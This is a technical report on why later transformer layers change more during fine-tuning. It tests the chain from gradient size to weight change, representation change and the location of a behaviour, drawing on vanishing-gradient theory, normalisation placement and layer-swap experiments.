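# Why later transformer layers change more during fine-tuning, and whether gradient size shows where learned behaviours are located

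## The claim, and the four steps that have to be tested

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already been trained on a large, general body of data (the base model). It adjusts the model's weights until its outputs resemble a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Researchers who compare a transformer before and after fine-tuning usually find the largest differences in the later layers, nearer the output. The early layers, nearer the input, seem to change little.

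A common explanation for why later layers change more during fine-tuning is that they are closest to the loss, the number that training reduces, and so receive the largest corrections. Many people then infer that the new behaviour is stored in those layers. This reasoning does not distinguish between gradients, weights, activations and behaviour, which researchers can measure separately and which do not always have the same pattern across the layers.

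### A transformer layer and its residual stream

A transformer turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers, also called blocks. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design. Each block has two sublayers. The self-attention sublayer mixes information between token positions, and the feed-forward sublayer applies the same small network to each position separately. The model adds each sublayer's output to that sublayer's input.

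Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total at each position the name "residual stream". If $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $f_k$ is what block $k$ adds, the stream after block $l$ is

$$h_l = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_l .$$

Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

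Transformers also need normalisation, an operation that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Its position defines two designs. In the notation of *Mix-LN* (2024), with $F$ for a sublayer and LN for normalisation:

- Post-norm: $\mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$. The model normalises the residual stream after each addition.
- Pre-norm: $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The model normalises only the sublayer's input, and the stream itself passes through untouched.

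The original transformer and BERT, a language model from 2018, are post-norm, while most large language models since then are pre-norm. This difference matters because much of the early evidence about fine-tuning comes from BERT.

### Loss, gradient and update

For a language model, the loss at one position is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token $y$. This loss is close to 0 when $p(y)$ is near 1 and rises to about 4.6 when $p(y)$ is 1%. The loss of a sequence is the average over its positions.

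The gradient is the set of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For each weight it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, starting from the loss and working back towards the input. For the weights $W_l$ of block $l$ in a model with $L$ blocks,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}\,\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l}\,\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial W_l}.$$

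An early block's gradient contains more of the middle factors than a late block's. The formula alone does not show whether those factors shrink the product, enlarge it or leave its size about the same. A layer's gradient norm is the size of its gradient on given data at a given moment.

An optimiser then turns the gradient into a change of the weights. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, write out the simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent:

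$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. The subtracted term is the update. Most fine-tuning runs instead use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so the update can differ considerably from the gradient.

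A layer's weight change is the difference between its weights before and after the whole run, which is the sum of all its updates. The relative weight change is the norm of this difference divided by the norm of the original weights.

In full fine-tuning the optimiser may alter every weight. A cheaper method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the formula compactly:

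$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x .$$

The frozen matrix is $\theta_0$. The product $\theta_B\theta_A$ has low rank because its two factors are long and thin, and a developer can permanently add it to $\theta_0$ after training. Training usually starts with $\theta_B$ at zero, so the model's outputs are initially unchanged. The gradient for $\theta_A$ contains $\theta_B$ as a factor, so it is exactly zero at the first step. Gradient norms from a LoRA run are therefore not interchangeable with gradient norms on the original weights.

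### The argument in four links

With these terms the popular argument becomes a chain:

1. Later layers receive larger gradients than early layers.
2. Larger gradients make larger weight changes.
3. Larger weight changes make larger representation changes, that is, larger differences between the activations of the base and the fine-tuned model on the same inputs.
4. The behaviour is located where the change is largest.

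Parts of this argument appear in current research. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), a study of 240 fine-tuning runs, describes the first three steps as the simple explanation that nobody had tested directly. (A depth profile is any of these quantities plotted against layer position.) The central hypothesis of *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong et al., 2026) is that the layers closest to the loss must change most to meet the new task. The paper also treats the size of a layer's weight change as a sign of how much the layer has adapted.

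Practical choices rest on the same chain of reasoning. Billa lists freezing the lower layers, placing LoRA matrices or other small trainable modules (adapters) late in the network, and setting higher learning rates for later layers. The *Tuning algorithms* documentation for LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning toolkit, describes a "freeze" mode that trains only the last two layers by default. *SlimFit* (2023) applies a related rule during training, freezing the layers with the smallest updates because it treats update size as a measure of a layer's importance. These methods can save memory and work well even if the chain of reasoning is wrong, because a model may be able to learn a task in several places.

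Link 1 depends on the architecture. Xiong and colleagues proved that in a post-norm transformer with random starting weights, the expected gradients are large near the output. In the pre-norm design, they found that gradients do not grow or decay across layers in this way. Their result applies to models at the start of pretraining, so it doesn't establish what happens in a pretrained model, but it does show that being close to the loss is not enough to give a layer a large gradient.

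The second link can fail because of the optimiser. If one layer's gradients are consistently ten times another's, plain gradient descent makes its updates ten times larger, while Adam largely cancels the difference. The total change also depends on the direction of the updates, since small updates that all point the same way can move the weights further than large ones that keep reversing.

Link 3 can fail even in a single matrix. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ and training changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, the output changes by $\Delta W x$. That can be zero even when $\Delta W$ is large, if the inputs have no component in the directions that $\Delta W$ affects. Because of the residual stream, activations at layer 20 can also differ between the two models when layer 20's weights are identical, if layer 5 now adds something different. Billa tested the link with an equal-step control, which rescales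 every layer's update to the same fraction of its weight norm. In GPT-2, trained further on next-token prediction, representation change still rose towards the output, somewhat more steeply than without the control. In the small model Pythia-160m, the slope vanished. Equal steps do not guarantee equal total weight changes, but the GPT-2 result is hard to explain by larger late updates.

On link 4, Zhao and colleagues found the largest changes in the top layers but got better results from training the middle ones. This shows where training works best, but is only indirect evidence of where an ordinary training run puts the behaviour. A more basic problem is that a large change may not affect the behaviour being studied. It may only alter tone or formatting, or have no visible effect.

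Each step needs its own measurement, because a later step can be true even if an earlier one is false. Gradients could be similar in size across the layers while activations still change most near the output, because changes from all the earlier blocks accumulate there. The behaviour might also depend on the later layers for reasons unrelated to gradient size.

### What it means to locate a behaviour

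*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) measures where a model changed most without concluding that the learned behaviour is located there. Its worked case compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on 150 prompts and finds the largest divergence at layer 22, the third from last. The profile of divergence across layers barely changed (correlations of 0.99) when the prompts were paraphrased or the training was repeated with other random seeds. The paper still labels the finding correlational and layer 22 a candidate. Repeating the measurement shows that the difference is stable, but not that it causes the behaviour.

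To establish a cause, a researcher has to intervene. The most direct intervention is a layer swap. Let $M(S)$ be a hybrid model with the fine-tuned weights in a set of layers $S$ and the base weights everywhere else. The researcher then scores the hybrid on the behaviour and asks two questions:

- Are the changes in $S$ enough? They are if $M(S)$ behaves like the fine-tuned model.
- Are the changes in $S$ needed? They are if the opposite hybrid, with base weights in $S$ and fine-tuned weights elsewhere, behaves like the base model.

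In this report, the location of a behaviour is the set of layers whose weight changes are needed for it or enough to produce it. These two sets can differ. If a behaviour requires changes in both layer 6 and layer 22, undoing either change removes it, so both are needed but neither is enough alone. If two layers have each learned the whole behaviour independently, either is enough and neither is needed. A claim about location should therefore specify whether the layers were shown to be needed or enough. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) makes this distinction for its own experiments, explaining that a large effect from disturbing a layer shows that the layer is necessary under that intervention, but not that it is sufficient or solely responsible.

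*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) shows how easily one test can be mistaken for both. Sharma and Trivedi ran a base and a fine-tuned model on the same input and, at a chosen layer $l$, replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the base model's at every token. This is equivalent to a hybrid with base weights up to layer $l$ and fine-tuned weights after it. If the hybrid reverts to the old behaviour, the relevant changes may lie in layers 1 to $l$, or the later layers may have changed in relevant ways but be unable to override the base model's activations. To distinguish these explanations, they also ran the swap in the other direction, testing whether fine-tuned activations from the same depth would install the behaviour in the base model. Some behaviours switched at similar depths in both directions. Others could be installed only by a swap at a much later layer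 than was needed to remove them.

A swap also needs a control, since replacing any large group of layers may disturb a model. *Many Biases, One Circuit (2026)* moved attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each other token, from one checkpoint of a model (the donor) to another. Swapping the patterns in a band of middle layers scored 0.72 and 0.73 on two measures of how far behaviour moved towards the donor in one training pipeline, Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in another, OLMo. The control swaps, which used random sets of six layers from outside the suspected region, scored below 0.3 in all eighty comparisons.

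That experiment replaced activations and left the weights unchanged. This is called activation patching, and it tests something different from a weight swap. Suppose fine-tuning has changed only layer 8 of a 30-layer model. On certain requests, layer 8 now adds a new vector to the residual stream, which causes layer 24, whose weights are unchanged, to raise the probability of a refusal. The activations differ from layer 8 onwards, but the predicted next word may first change at layer 24. Patching the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the base model at layer 15 would also produce the refusal, because the stream already contains the vector at that point. Only the weight swap would show that the training change responsible for the refusal is in layer 8.

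### Where the belief came from

The idea that early layers are general and later ones specific to a task comes from a 2014 study of image recognition. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers above them on the other half of the classes. Copying the first two layers barely affected accuracy, but copying four or more reduced it.

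Yosinski and colleagues ran a control in which the frozen layers and the new ones learned from the same half of the classes. Accuracy still fell when the network was split in the middle, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another and the new upper layers could not relearn that fit. This effect accounted for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5. The features' specificity to their original task was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7. The experiment measured how useful old features are for a new task, not how far fine-tuning moves each layer.

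Howard and Ruder turned the idea into a training recipe for language processing in 2018. They divided the learning rate by 2.6 for each step down from the last layer and unfroze the layers one at a time from the top, reasoning that the last layer holds the least general knowledge. Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of network, with three layers, so the rates at top and bottom differed by a factor of about 7. In a twelve-layer transformer, the same rule would give a factor of about 37,000. If later layers change more in such a run, the recipe is partly responsible. Gradual unfreezing did not become a general rule for transformers, and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports slightly worse performance with it on every task.

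*What Would Elsa Do?* (2019), a paper on freezing layers, presented the prevailing view as being that later layers change more during fine-tuning, and cited a study by Kovaleva and colleagues as evidence that BERT's last few layers change most. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, by Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), examined the pattern more closely in the twelve-layer BERT. For each layer of the base and fine-tuned models, they calculated how similar the activations of 5,000 tokens were to one another, then correlated the two models' similarities, so that a score of 1 means no change. After training on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the second-to-last layer still scored 0.84. A model trained for question answering stayed close to the base through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Training on grammatical parsing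 changed the activations from layers 4 and 5 onwards.

Each layer was equally far from the loss in all three cases, so distance alone cannot explain why the changes reached such different depths. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that higher layers change more, but found that their activations kept a correlation above 0.5 with the originals, so fine-tuning did not rebuild these layers from nothing. Merchant and colleagues warned that their similarity measure does not show whether a change matters for behaviour. They suggested vanishing gradients as a first-order explanation for the overall pattern, since these would leave the most change in the layers closest to the loss.

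## How to tell this apart from the vanishing-gradient problem

The vanishing-gradient problem is a training failure in which a network's early layers receive so little signal that they barely learn. People often also say that the gradient "vanishes" on its way back from the loss to explain why early layers change little during fine-tuning, as Merchant and colleagues suggested for BERT in 2020. The claim about fine-tuning is weaker and concerns how change is divided among layers that can all learn. A model can show this uneven division without the training failure, and a few measurements can distinguish the two.

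### Why gradients shrink or grow with depth

Let $g_l = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations leaving layer $l$. This is the backward signal that reaches the layer. Each layer also has a Jacobian, $J_k = \partial h_k/\partial h_{k-1}$, a matrix of derivatives showing how its output responds to small changes in its input. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by one (transposed) Jacobian for every layer it passes through:

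$$g_l = J_{l+1}^{\top} J_{l+2}^{\top}\cdots J_L^{\top}\, g_L .$$

If each multiplication changes the length of the signal by a factor $c$, the signal at layer $l$ is $c^{\,L-l}$ times its original length. The number of layers is in the exponent, so even a modest factor has a large effect in a deep network.

In a plain network, which has no residual connections, each layer computes $h_k = a(W_k h_{k-1})$, where $a$ is a simple nonlinear function. With one neuron per layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each layer by $a'(z)\,w$, the function's slope times the weight. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, gives the condition for vanishing as $|a'(z)\,w| < 1$ at every layer. The sigmoid, a common choice in early networks, has a slope of at most 0.25, so the weight would need a magnitude of at least 4 to keep the gradient from shrinking.

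Wider layers are connected by many paths. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates their combined effect. If every derivative has size $\epsilon$ and every layer has $d$ nodes, the gradient $k$ layers below the output is at most about $\epsilon^{k+1}d^k$. Each additional layer multiplies this bound by $\epsilon d$, which would be 0.8 with 100 nodes and derivatives of 0.008.

Suppose a network has 24 layers and the factor is 0.8 throughout. The signal is multiplied by this factor 23 times between layer 24 and layer 1, and $0.8^{23} \approx 0.006$, so about 0.6% remains. With 48 layers, only 0.003% would remain. In the 24-layer network, a factor of 1.25 would make the signal about 170 times larger by layer 1, which is the exploding-gradient problem. Real networks can lose signal faster than in this example. In a four-layer network shown in the 2022 review, the first layer was learning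 100 times more slowly than the fourth after 400 passes through the data, or about 4.6 times more slowly per layer.

Changing the learning rate does not solve the vanishing-gradient problem. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains, a rate large enough for the early layers makes the late ones unstable. A rate that suits the late layers may leave the early weights unchanged, because their updates are smaller than the computer's numerical precision.

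Sepp Hochreiter described the problem in 1991 in a thesis on recurrent networks, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues analysed it further in 1994. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, so similar factors recur throughout the product. Better starting weights and normalisation layers later removed much of the difficulty, according to *Global Prompt Cell* (2023), a paper on adapting language models. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual networks in 2015 to address degradation, a separate problem in which adding layers reduced accuracy even on the training data. The researchers thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, and their networks already used normalisation. Residual connections still have a large effect on the gradient product.

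### What the residual connection changes

A residual layer adds its output to its input, $h_k = h_{k-1} + f_k(h_{k-1})$. Its Jacobian is therefore $I + A_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A_k$ is the derivative of $f_k$. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, expands the product of these Jacobians as

$$\prod_k (I + A_k) = I + \sum_k A_k + R,$$

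where $R$ contains every product of two or more of the $A_k$. The first term, $I$, is a direct path along which the signal can travel from the output to any layer without alteration.

In the one-neuron case, if each $A_k$ is 0.05, then each factor is 1.05, and the product of 23 factors is $1.05^{23} \approx 3.1$. The gradient therefore grows about threefold towards the input, even though the first layer is the farthest from the loss. In the expansion, the direct path contributes 1, the single terms 1.15 and the remainder about 0.92. Without the residual connection, each factor would be 0.05, and the gradient would shrink to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size.

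The direct path does not guarantee that the gradient will avoid vanishing, because the other terms can cancel it. If each $A_k$ were −0.2, each factor would again be 0.8, and only 0.6% of the gradient would reach the first layer. Emadi makes the general point that the identity term describes the structure of the product but does not set a minimum gradient norm.

Pre-norm transformers have this direct path. In a post-norm transformer, normalisation acts on the stream itself, so the Jacobian of a sublayer becomes $N_k(I + A_k)$, where $N_k$ is the derivative of the normalisation. $N_k$ therefore also acts on the part of the signal that would otherwise have travelled unchanged.

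### Backward signals and weight gradients

The backward signal $g_l$ and the gradient of a layer's weights are different quantities, and they can have different depth profiles. For a linear layer, $h_l = W_l h_{l-1}$, the weight gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l} = g_l\, h_{l-1}^{\top},$$

so its size depends on the layer's input as well as on the signal. If the 24-layer example is linear, the activations also shrink by 0.8 per layer on their way forward. Layer 1 receives 0.6% of the signal and a full-sized input, while layer 24 receives the full signal and an input that has shrunk to 0.6%. Their weight gradients are equal.

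In the blog post *Myths about exploding gradients*, McGreivy tested this in a five-layer network that classified handwritten digits. Making the starting weights up to 100 times larger or smaller than usual changed the overall size of the weight gradients, but these gradients stayed about the same size from layer to layer. The gradients of the biases (constants that each layer adds) grew or shrank with depth because, unlike the weight gradients, they do not depend on the layer's input.

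In transformers, normalisation removes most of this cancellation by keeping sublayer inputs at a roughly fixed size. It is still important to state which gradient a plot shows, because a steep fall in the backward signal does not prove that the weight gradients fall equally steeply.

### A training failure versus an uneven share

When a network trains from random weights and its gradients vanish, the early layers stay close to random. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes them as "not really doing anything other than randomly transforming the input", and the later layers have to work with the result. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the early layers already contain what they learned during pretraining, so they can be useful even if they change very little.

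Successful pretraining is also evidence against a severe vanishing gradient in the same architecture. If almost no signal had reached the early layers, they would not have learned much during pretraining. This evidence is indirect, because gradients depend on the current weights and data, both of which differ in fine-tuning.

The size of the gradient difference also matters. If the last layer's gradient is three times the first layer's, both layers can learn, and Adam largely removes the difference when it computes the updates. The blog post *Fine-tuning with sparse updates* points out that the optimiser can make sizeable updates even where gradients are very small. If the first layer still changes much less than the last, a threefold ratio is a poor explanation. A ratio of a billion could explain it, because the first layer might then receive little more than numerical noise.

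Equalising ordinary gradient differences does not necessarily help either. In *CascadeFormer* (2026), the later layers of a transformer contributed less to its performance than the early ones. Rescaling the gradients during training so that every layer's had the same norm reduced the later layers' contribution. Repeating the last four layers of an eight-layer model, so that gradients reached them along more paths, increased their contribution. The gradients in those layers also grew, but the rescaling result suggests that size alone was not the reason.

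### Three checks

The quickest check is the ratio of the first block's gradient norm to the last block's. Both norms should come from the same batch of fine-tuning data, before the first update, and should use the gradients of the original weights, not of LoRA matrices. It is best to exclude the input embeddings and the output matrix, which differ from the blocks in size and function.

A ratio $r$ in a model with $L$ blocks corresponds to an average factor of $r^{1/(L-1)}$ per block. In a 24-block model, a ratio of one third means an average factor of 0.95, while one millionth means 0.55. Vanishing gradients have no fixed threshold, but a gradient a few times smaller is very unlikely to stop a layer from learning. The ratio can also be above 1. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) found that squared gradients in two Llama 3.2 models were generally larger in the early blocks, though they rose again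 at the end.

The second check is whether the loss of signal compounds across layers. On a plot of the logarithm of the gradient norm against layer number, shrinkage by a constant factor per layer appears as a straight line, while a loss at one place appears as a step. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured a large one-time loss at the output layer of language models. This layer turns a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. Backpropagation compresses the gradient into the smaller space, which removes 95–99% of its norm. Because this happens before the gradient reaches any block, it may slow the training of the whole model, but it can't explain why block 3 changes less than block 20.

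A researcher can also train only the early layers and freeze the rest. The gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers above, so if the early layers learn the task, enough of it must be reaching them. *DiaBlo* (2025) reports this experiment for Llama3-8B, a 32-layer model, on school mathematics problems. The DiaBlo method trains only certain blocks of entries within each weight matrix.

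| Layers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

The layers farthest from the loss gave the best result, so their gradients did not vanish enough to stop them learning. This does not show that they would do most of the learning in an ordinary run, when all 32 layers can change. A poor result from the early layers would be harder to interpret, because they could receive a strong gradient and still be poorly suited to learning that task.

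### Transformers whose gradients did vanish

Two studies from 2026 show what vanishing gradients look like in a transformer. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times. Their block had 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, and the model used it four times, for a total depth of 96. They trained versions from random weights, with normalisation placed differently in each, and recorded each layer's weight gradients separately for every pass.

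On the second pass, gradients in layers 0 to 22 of the post-norm version were 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in layer 23, and almost all the learning took place in layer 23. This range implies that the gradient in layer 22 was already at least 100,000 times smaller than in layer 23, so part of the decline was a sharp drop between those two layers. Gradients that shrank by a constant factor per layer would not show this pattern.

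In the pre-norm version, the gradient was only about eight times larger at the first layer than at the last. This is the reverse of what the "closest to the loss" explanation predicts. The gradient grew by an average of about 9% per layer towards the input, somewhat more than the 5% in the worked example.

The post-norm model also performed much worse. After 19,000 training steps, it had a loss of 7.37, compared with 2.11 for a pre-norm model with the same final stage. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.06% and 12% for the correct next token. Marchenko and colleagues tried increasing the post-norm model's learning rate gradually over 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, and using a larger batch of data, but neither helped. Using the block three times or fewer reduced the loss to between 2.66 and 2.82, which shows that the failure depended on depth as well as on where the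 normalisation was.

In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar failure as it happened in a 48-layer post-norm model with about 180 million parameters. In a collapsed model, the vectors at different token positions become nearly identical. Attention makes the vectors more alike from the start because, with random weights, it roughly averages all the tokens seen so far. Training could in principle correct this, but the gradients become too weak in the early layers.

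The analysis gives an upper limit on the backward factor for each sublayer once the vectors have become identical:

$$c = \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Here $y$ is the stream vector just before normalisation and $d$ is the number of entries in it. The fraction is the shrinkage from normalisation, which becomes stronger as $y$ grows. The other term, $\alpha$, measures how much the sublayer and its residual connection together enlarge the signal. If $\alpha$ is 2 and the typical entry of $y$ has size 3, then $c$ is about 0.67. A layer has two sublayers, so the factor for the whole layer is about 0.44, and after ten layers at most 0.03% of the signal remains.

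In the training run Wang and colleagues examined, the collapse came at about step 2,644. The stream vectors grew, and $c$ fell below 1 in most of the measured sublayers. Within about ten steps, gradients in the early layers dropped by orders of magnitude, while those in later layers changed much less. After the collapse, the loss stayed near the level a model would reach by ignoring context and predicting each token by how common it is.

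The same model trained stably for 40,000 steps with a learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$ instead of $8\times10^{-4}$. Post-norm therefore makes vanishing gradients more likely but not inevitable, so BERT's design alone does not show that its gradients vanished. Both teams used AdamW, which compensates for ordinary differences in gradient size but did not prevent these failures.

### Gradient suppression as an explanation for late-layer change

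Some of the confusion arises because researchers use the phrase "gradient attenuation" for different effects. Cheng Tan's lecture slides list it as a possible reason pre-norm models train better than post-norm ones. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) uses it for the gap between the output layer and all the layers inside the model.

*Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* (Wang Zixian, 2025) attributes late-layer change to a related effect it calls "gradient suppression". According to the paper, gradients in BERT decay so quickly through the middle and lower layers that fine-tuning is effectively confined to the upper ones. The model can't rebuild its lower-level features, so it has to recombine its existing high-level ones. The experiments took a BERT model already trained to classify sentiment on one dataset and trained it further on a dataset of film reviews.

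Part of the evidence comes from comparing a model trained for eight passes through the first dataset with a model trained for one. When all layers were trainable on the second dataset, the average backward signal was about 20 times smaller in the longer-trained model, but the average weight gradients were much closer, at 1.32 and 1.67. A difference in the average also gives little information about how the signal changes with depth. When a model is confident and correct, the derivative of the loss at its output is small, and this weakens the signal to every layer alike.

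The paper does report a steep drop in the signal around layers 5 to 7, which is more relevant. But its results from training different layers suggest that the layers below the drop could still learn. In the longer-trained model, LoRA matrices in layers 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 reached 91.59% accuracy, compared with 91.46% from training the top two layers directly. The two choices performed about equally well, since the difference is within the variation between repeated runs.

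Wang Zixian interprets the LoRA result as the removal of a blockage. However, LoRA's added matrices normally have no effect on the model at the start, so they initially leave its backward signal unchanged and could only begin learning from the signal that was already reaching those layers. The two sentiment tasks are similar, and the model may not have needed to learn much, so this is weaker evidence than the results for Llama3-8B.

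## Which layers receive the largest gradients

The popular argument begins with the claim that later layers receive larger gradients than early ones. Near the start of training, most measurements support this claim for post-norm transformers and contradict it for pre-norm ones. The layers are equally far from the loss in both designs, but normalisation affects the gradients differently as they pass backward through the network.

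### How normalisation rescales the backward signal

Because normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation $\sigma$, a small nudge to an input that is ten times larger moves the output only a tenth as far. For a long vector with mean zero, *Mix-LN* gives the derivative as approximately

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_x} I .$$

On the backward pass, normalisation therefore multiplies the signal by $1/\sigma_x$. This factor takes the place of $N_k$ in the post-norm Jacobian from the previous section. If $A$ is the derivative of a sublayer with respect to its input, and $B$ its derivative with respect to its normalised input, the Jacobians are approximately

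$$\text{post-norm: } \frac{1}{\sigma}(I + A), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } I + \frac{1}{\sigma}B .$$

In the pre-norm design, $1/\sigma$ affects only the part of the signal that passes through the sublayer.

Xiong and colleagues estimated the post-norm factor for random starting weights. A vector that has just left a normalisation has variance 1. The feed-forward sublayer adds an independent vector of variance 1/2, so the next normalisation receives a vector of variance 3/2 and multiplies the backward signal by $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. Over the layers between layer $l$ and the last layer $L$, these factors give

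$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{(L-l)/2} .$$

This term between the last and first layers is about 0.11 in a 12-layer model and 0.009 in a 24-layer model. It only partly predicts the gradient, because the factors $(I + A)$ can enlarge the signal and offset some of the shrinkage. Xiong and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

### What the 2020 theorem proves

Their formal theorem covers only one matrix, the second feed-forward matrix of the last layer, $W^{2,L}$. For vectors with $d$ entries and a model with $L$ layers, it gives these upper limits on the gradient norm:

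$$\text{post-norm: } \left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W^{2,L}}\right\rVert \le O\!\left(d\sqrt{\ln d}\right), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } \left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W^{2,L}}\right\rVert \le O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\right).$$

The $O$ notation leaves out constant multipliers. The post-norm limit does not depend on the number of layers $L$, while the pre-norm limit falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Making a pre-norm model four times deeper halves the limit for its last layer, even though that layer is still right next to the loss.

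The proof assumes random Gaussian weights and inputs, a single attention head, and query and key matrices set to zero, so that every token attends equally to all the others. It also assumes that the derivatives are bounded and that the lengths of the hidden vectors stay close to their averages. The limits then hold with a probability slightly below 0.99. A pretrained model doesn't meet these assumptions, because its weights are far from random and its attention is selective.

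The theorem also compares the last layers of different models rather than the layers within one model. To compare layers within a model, Xiong and colleagues relied on the preliminary analysis and on measurements in a German–English translation model with a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder. At initialisation, the gradients of the feed-forward matrices rose with depth in the post-norm version and were almost level in the pre-norm version. When the researchers increased the encoder and decoder from 6 to 14 layers each, the last layer's gradient norm stayed at about 1.6 in the post-norm model but fell in the pre-norm model, as the theorem suggests.

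Because of the large gradients in late layers, post-norm models needed a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually from almost zero. The translation model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with the warm-up and 8.45 without it. The post-norm gradients were very small after the warm-up, so the profile at initialisation did not last even through the early part of training.

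### The growing residual stream in pre-norm models

In a pre-norm model, nothing resets the size of the residual stream, so it grows as blocks add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if each of $L$ blocks adds an independent random vector of length 1, the stream's squared length is $L$ on average, so its length grows as $\sqrt{L}$. Xiong and colleagues showed that in a transformer with random weights, the average squared length of the stream entering layer $l$ lies between $(1 + l/2)\,d$ and $(1 + 3l/2)\,d$.

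This growth shapes the gradient in a way that a simple estimate can show. Let $v_k$ be the variance of the stream after block $k$, and suppose each block adds an independent vector of variance $s$, so that $v_k = v_{k-1} + s$. On the way back, block $k$ passes on the direct signal and adds an independent part whose squared length is $s/v_{k-1}$ times as large. The squared length of the signal therefore grows by the factor

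$$1 + \frac{s}{v_{k-1}} = \frac{v_k}{v_{k-1}} .$$

Multiplying these factors from block $L$ down to block $l$ cancels everything except the two ends:

$$\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_L\rVert} \approx \sqrt{\frac{v_L}{v_l}} = \frac{\sigma_L}{\sigma_l} .$$

Pre-norm models also apply a final normalisation before the output matrix, which multiplies the signal to every block by $1/\sigma_L$. Combining the two results makes $\lVert g_l\rVert$ proportional to $1/\sigma_l$. The signal reaching a block therefore depends on the size of the stream at that block, and not explicitly on the number of layers between the block and the loss. Because normalisation gives sublayer inputs a fixed size, the weight gradients should vary across layers in roughly the same way.

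If the residual stream starts with variance 1 and every block adds 1, the first block of a 24-block model receives a gradient about 3.5 times as large as the last block does. Half of the decline occurs by block 4. In a six-block model the ratio is only 1.9, which may be why Xiong and colleagues found almost equal gradients across the layers of their small model. The first layer also had the larger gradient in the previous section's pre-norm looped model, where it was eight times the last layer's.

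Training changes how the variance of hidden vectors grows with depth. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked this variance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. In the pre-norm model, it rose about linearly with depth at initialisation, but after training on several billion tokens it rose exponentially and reached extremely large values. In the post-norm model, it stayed roughly constant throughout. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers in pre-norm models, from 12 to 32, and found that the variance at the last layer was higher in models with more layers.

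Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, analysed what this means for later blocks. They bound the derivative of the final stream with respect to the first by

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants of the network. If the variance grows linearly, this limit grows in proportion to $L$. If it grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the whole product stays below a fixed number. A block whose factor is close to 1 behaves almost like the identity, because its output barely responds to changes in the stream.

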